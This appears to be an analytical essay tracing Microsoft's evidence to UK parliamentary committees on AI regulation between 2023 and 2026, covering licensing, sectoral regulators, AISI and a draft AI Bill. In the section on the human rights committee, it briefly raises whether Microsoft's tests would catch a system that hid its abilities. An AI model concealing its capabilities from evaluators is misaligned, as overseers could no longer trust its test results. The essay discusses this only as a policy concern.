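### The blueprint for the UK

Microsoft also wrote a British version of its proposals, *Governing AI: A blueprint for the UK*. The booklet has no printed date, but Microsoft (2024) lists the launch post among its UK stories for February 2024, so it was published that month, a year after Milward's hearing. One page still calls the summit "upcoming", though Microsoft refers to it elsewhere as a past event, so the word is probably left over from an earlier draft. Microsoft seems to have reused other material too, since one highlighted quotation promises to test its systems "even before the AI Act is implemented", and Britain had no AI Act.

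In the foreword, Clare Barclay, chief executive of Microsoft UK, applauded the government for hosting the summit. The company said it continued to support AISI and would work with it to improve safety practices. It also announced that it would spend £2.5 billion on British datacentres over three years, its largest investment in 40 years in the country. That seems inconsistent with Milward's warning about a "business unfriendly" Britain.

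Microsoft was more cautious about licences than it had been in May. It still listed support for a licensing regime among its commitments, and its diagram of the layers still included licences. But the matching sentence in the booklet for British readers called only for "new regulations" for powerful models, instead of the "new regulations and licensing" in the May text, and that passage no longer mentioned a new government agency. A few pages later, the booklet included licensing in a voluntary code for the G7 countries, which governments would then write into their own systems. Microsoft may have been tactful towards a government that did not want to legislate yet. Either way, a British minister could have read the booklet without feeling much pressure to set up a licensing body.

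This material contains no statement by Milward about the summit. He is not among the credited contributors, who include Barclay and Smith, and it was Larter who spoke to the Lords.

### A change of position, or an addition?

Milward's evidence in February was incompatible with licensing AI models. He told MPs to regulate the use of AI "rather than the AI itself", and compared AI to cars, saying the same rules would work for the Model T, the Veyron and anything faster. Microsoft's licensing proposal, by contrast, singles out the most powerful models. In its British booklet, the company wrote that a year of work with frontier models had led it to conclude that the law should follow the layers of the technology.

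OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and Bing was already running on it when Milward gave evidence, so new technology cannot be the whole explanation. The politics had changed faster, and by late May the White House had called in the leading AI companies to ask for safety commitments and Altman had told Congress that he wanted licences.

There is also a good case that Microsoft kept Milward's policy and added a layer of licensing beneath it. Its rules for applications are the same as his, and in the British booklet it welcomed the government's plan to rely on sectoral regulators. Milward had asked for principles on how algorithms operate and for a mechanism to prevent extreme outcomes, and a licence could be that mechanism. A hospital or bank using AI would face almost the same rules he had recommended.

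"Addition" describes the policy as a whole better, but it doesn't justify the argument Milward gave the MPs. He had said that Britain could not control how a Chinese company builds its AI and should therefore concentrate on use. In May Microsoft acknowledged a similar difficulty, writing that it was "currently trivial" to move a model from one country to another, but concluded that countries should cooperate on licensing. An MP who followed Milward's February advice literally would have had to oppose what Microsoft asked for in May.

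## Has the position changed since 2023?

Milward still wants Britain to concentrate on the uses of AI, but in February 2026 he also supported some regulation of models and told MPs that Microsoft had written a draft AI Bill. The committee that questioned him in 2023 asked for a bill about six months later, but the government at the time declined to introduce one.

### What the committee did with his evidence

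The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (31 August 2023), cites Milward in six paragraphs. Several of the citations are uncontroversial. He compared recent events in AI to a new industrial revolution, pointed out that the technology was not new, and called it a "co-pilot, not an autopilot" for people at work.

The committee misleadingly listed Milward among the industry supporters of the government's white paper. He had given evidence five weeks before the government published it, and the words the MPs quoted come from his answer about Mary Warnock. He would probably have approved of the white paper anyway, because ministers promised in it to focus on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", which is almost exactly what he had told the MPs to do.

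The committee agreed with him that relying on sectoral regulators was a sensible start, because new regulators take time to set up. It asked ministers to check whether the existing regulators had the money, staff and legal powers to regulate AI.

It also collected evidence on facial recognition, Milward's favourite example, that complicates his argument. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the Metropolitan Police's software, told the MPs that it began to show a bias against black people when the operator set a low threshold for declaring a match. He believed the police had not been using such settings, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch said they had in 2017 and 2018. The user chooses the threshold, so a rule on use could cover it. But writing a sensible rule would require testing the software first, and a police force can't be expected to do that alone.

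The MPs quoted Milward's remark that the EU's approach was a model of how not to do it. They also cited a more specific complaint from Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK, who said that the EU's fixed list of high-risk uses would become outdated. By then Milward also had a better case than in February. The European Parliament had adopted a version of the AI Act that, executives at 150 businesses said in an open letter, would heavily regulate foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) regardless of their use.

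The committee drew a different conclusion from Europe's example, though. It warned that if Britain passed no AI law for three years, the EU's Act could become the global standard, and it asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session starting that November. Given his dislike of the EU's rules, Milward had reason to take the warning seriously, and the bill need not have alarmed him. At a minimum, it would have placed no duty on model developers and required only that regulators pay due regard to the white paper's five principles, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions.

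The MPs were more guarded about big companies' requests for regulation. They wrote that such calls could not responsibly be ignored, but that firms with an advantage sometimes use regulation to defend it against newcomers. They did not name any company, but the warning applies well to the licensing regime Microsoft had proposed three months earlier.

### The government's conditions for binding rules

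Ministers replied in November 2023 that they did not want to rush to legislate. The following month Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told the committee that every government would have to legislate eventually, but that acting too early could stifle innovation.

The government gave its full answer on 6 February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation, and named Microsoft among its supporters. Regulators would apply the five principles without a new law and would share £10 million to build their expertise. Ministers rejected blanket rules that applied to AI "regardless of how they are used", a position Milward also held.

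They treated the most capable general-purpose models differently. As the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recorded, the government said it would legislate on these models if three things were true:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had found a targeted way to reduce the risk.
- They were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively.
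- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.

The government had therefore accepted in principle that rules on use might not be enough for frontier models, but it had not said who would judge whether the conditions were met, or by what measure. In its final report of May 2024, the committee asked for criteria, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also asked ministers to make quarterly reports to Parliament on whether the criteria had been met.

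With an election approaching, the MPs no longer demanded an immediate bill, but asked the next government to be ready to introduce one if regulators and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. They do not quote Milward in their chapters on legislation and regulators, but they do compare the regulators' funding with Microsoft's turnover. If the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans shared the £10 million equally, each would receive about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" and suggested a levy on the industry. The lack of funding is a practical weakness in Milward's approach, which leaves nearly all the work to those regulators.

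The MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were also worried by reports that AISI was struggling to get access to companies' models for testing before release. If the reports were right, they were directly relevant to the government's condition about voluntary commitments. The committee had moved a little closer to Milward on Europe. It noted criticism of the EU's AI Act as top-down and prescriptive, but also thought the American approach relied too much on voluntary promises, and said Britain was entitled to its own approach. The committee published the government's reply in January 2025, after Labour had come to power.

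### Milward's evidence in February 2026

Milward gave evidence to MPs again on 10 February 2026, as Microsoft's vice-president of corporate affairs in the UK. The hearing, the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), was mainly about trade and investment, and the MPs asked only a few questions about AI regulation.

His argument for regulating the uses of AI had hardly changed. At Q335 he recommended regulating the way companies deploy an AI service "as opposed to regulating the AI itself". He brought up facial recognition again, this time contrasting its use to unlock a computer with its use to find military targets. He still described Microsoft as a maker of Lego blocks.

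His comments on models were new. He praised Britain for seeking a balance between "model and use case regulation", and described model regulation as a way to make sure customers understand what a model can do, what it depends on and what it is best suited to. He called such measures very sensible. They would help with a problem in the approach he set out in 2023, which would have left a hospital or bank legally responsible for a component it could not inspect.

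The model regulation Milward described was modest. It would require developers to describe their products to customers in a consistent way. He did not mention compulsory safety tests or permission to release a model, and a clear description would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous one. Later in the same answer, he said the sensible approach was to get away from regulating the service itself and focus on the use case. "Balance" was a generous word for a policy that still leaned heavily towards regulating uses. It was also a generous word for Britain's position, since the country had no general law requiring developers to test or document their models.

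He was more positive about voluntary testing. He said at Q312 that Britain had "come out of the blocks very fast" with AISI, and he wanted its work with the United States to continue even though the technology agreement between the two countries was on hold. AISI examines models, so his support for its work clearly added to what he had recommended in 2023.

Milward had also softened his language about Europe without changing his mind. He said other jurisdictions regretted regulating so fast, and confirmed that he meant the European approach. He called it bureaucratic and said it concentrated on the wrong kinds of transparency, but he gave no example, and he had named no provision in 2023 either. When the chair, Liam Byrne, suggested at Q337 that Britain's approach was designed to fit with America's, Milward corrected him and placed it between the American and European approaches. He thought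 the American approach was perhaps a little too light, because people need some regulation before they will trust the technology.

In 2023 Milward warned that investors increasingly saw Britain as a tough place to be regulated. He later told MPs that Microsoft had made an additional investment of about £23 billion in autumn 2025. When Byrne asked whether Britain's approach to AI put trade and investment with America at risk, he answered, "It has not so far." Britain had passed no general AI law in the meantime, so his earlier worry about heavy regulation had not really been tested.

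### The draft AI Bill

At Q321, the Labour MP Antonia Bance asked whether Milward would support American pressure to change Britain's digital services tax or its Online Safety Act. He replied that Microsoft had long advocated stronger regulation and had "gone as far as to write a draft AI Bill" with sections it considered sensible. Bance then asked about the American government, and nobody asked what the draft bill said.

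No text of the draft has turned up. It could be a licensing law along the lines of Microsoft's 2023 proposals, or a much lighter law under which developers would document their models. The two would have very different effects on Microsoft and its competitors, so the existence of a draft is little evidence of how strict the company wants Parliament to be.

Milward was not pressing for a bill either. At Q334 he said that "pausing a little rather than running headlong into AI regulation" had served the country extremely well. At Q335 he said he understood that the government preferred to work sector by sector instead of through a single bill, and he agreed with that direction. The 2023 committee had urged ministers to accelerate, not pause.

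The two positions can be reconciled. A company may prefer no new law for now and still want ministers to consider its own proposed wording when they change their minds. Milward said at Q336 that Microsoft had encouraged the government to regulate, but to stick to its existing principles. His claim to have advocated stronger regulation "for a long time" is fair as a description of Microsoft, which had been asking for licences since May 2023, but it fits his own evidence from February 2023 less well.

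### What Microsoft told the human rights committee

Fifteen days later another Microsoft witness, Ginny Badanes, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. She runs the company's Tech for Society programme. The transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), is uncorrected, so neither she nor the members had yet had the chance to correct it.

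Badanes agreed with Milward that Britain had made a sensible start and was right to distinguish between models and uses. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that she and Rob Sherman of Meta broadly supported the government's plans. But on several subjects she went further than Milward had in either of his appearances.

Microsoft has taken up the question of catastrophic risk since 2023, when Milward did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was. When Lord Rook asked about human extinction at Q96, Badanes called it a low-probability but extremely high risk. She said Microsoft had a framework for its most capable models that covered chemical and biological dangers, cyber operations, advanced autonomy and the loss of human control. The last two are close to what Katherine Fletcher had been asking about. Badanes did not explain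 how Microsoft's tests would catch a system that hid its abilities.

Badanes also gave a better answer on bias than Milward, who had not known whether Microsoft made sure that Bing's testers were diverse. She said that Microsoft's teams look for groups missing from the training data and then measure a model's accuracy separately for different groups, because a model can do well on average but poorly for some of them. Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, asked how much control Microsoft had when other firms' models powered Copilot, its AI assistant. Badanes acknowledged that Microsoft had more control over its own smaller models, but said it put the others through similar checks before deploying them.

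Baroness Chakrabarti asked who should be held responsible when someone suffers after relying on a model's bad legal advice, or when a chatbot encourages a person towards suicide. Badanes said that responsibility should rest with whoever has "meaningful control", which might be the developer, the company deploying the model, the platform or a malicious user. In a fraud, she would blame the fraudster but also expect the tool's maker to close any gap that had made the fraud too easy. Her approach is fairer than making the customer bear most of the risk. But an injured person would still have to work out which of several companies had control, while knowing much less about that than the companies do.

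Badanes also asked for more international agreement. She said that differing national rules were a nuisance for Microsoft but that big companies would "figure it out". She was more concerned that a patchwork of rules might fail to deal with the risks. Asked about defences against the most serious threats, she pointed to aviation, where an aeroplane can cross several countries under shared safety standards. Her comparison supports regulating models better than Milward's comparison with cars supported his case against it, because aviation authorities approve aircraft as well as regulating how airlines fly them.

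Badanes's main recommendation, at Q98, was that Britain should adopt "interoperable risk-based obligations for high-impact and high-capability AI systems". These obligations would take into account the model's own capability as well as its impact, which depends largely on how it is used. The EU's Act also grades its obligations by risk, and by 2024 it included specific requirements for general-purpose models. Microsoft may well object to the EU's paperwork, but Badanes's recommendation has more in common with the EU's approach than Milward's criticism would suggest.

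Microsoft then wrote to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which lists the letter as *Correspondence from Microsoft on AI, 16 March 2026* (2026). The letter probably covered at least what the company had learned from checking players' ages on its Xbox games service, since Badanes had offered to send that.

In October 2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for global rules, independent evaluators and mandatory incident reports. All of these could apply to a developer before anybody misuses its model, so they go well beyond Milward's idea of informing customers. Mandatory reports would also address a weakness that the Bing launch exposed, when a user's complaint about the Indian test sat on a support forum for weeks. Abusive replies from a chatbot may or may not count as incidents, depending on how the rules define the term.

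### The promises of 2023

Microsoft promised in 2023 to publish an annual report on how it manages AI, and it still does. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also rewrote its internal rules so that they could adapt more easily to new abilities and risks. However, the company is reporting on itself, and the number of reviews does not show how strict they were.

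The other commitment, to support licences for powerful models, is harder to find in what Microsoft has told Parliament recently. Neither Milward nor Badanes mentioned licensing in February 2026. Milward had an obvious chance to raise it when he explained what he meant by model regulation, and Badanes had a chance when Sir Desmond Swayne invited her to suggest the committee's two most important recommendations. Her second was about labelling AI-generated content.

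Under its own rules, Microsoft does some of what a licence would require. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company identifies highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge and leaves less capable ones to its ordinary procedures. Badanes said that Microsoft also tests these highly capable models for the gravest risks and consults outside experts. But Microsoft can revise the framework whenever it likes, and expects to revise it significantly, whereas a licensing body could refuse permission. In 2023 Microsoft argued that society should not depend on developers' restraint alone.

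Microsoft no longer leads with licences when it makes its case to British politicians, while its models and everyone else's have become far more capable. This doesn't prove that the company has abandoned licences, which may be in the draft bill.

### British law in 2026

Britain still relies mostly on general laws and existing regulators. The Data Protection Act, the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act apply when an organisation uses AI, and Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. Badanes also pointed to Britain's action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as an example of starting with the worst harms.

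The government has not brought these together in an AI Act. In February 2026 Lord Chris Holmes complained in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that ministers had neither introduced draft AI legislation nor consulted on any. Holmes campaigns for such a law, but Milward, who was content with the government's approach, described the same sector-by-sector policy that month. In May the AI minister still listed regulation at the point of use among his priorities, and no government AI bill appears to have followed. AISI still has no power to stop a company releasing a model.

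Some MPs want to go much further than Microsoft has proposed. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted to prevent the development of superintelligent systems in Britain and beyond. It would regulate the technology itself, regardless of its intended use. It is a private member's bill without the government's backing, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.
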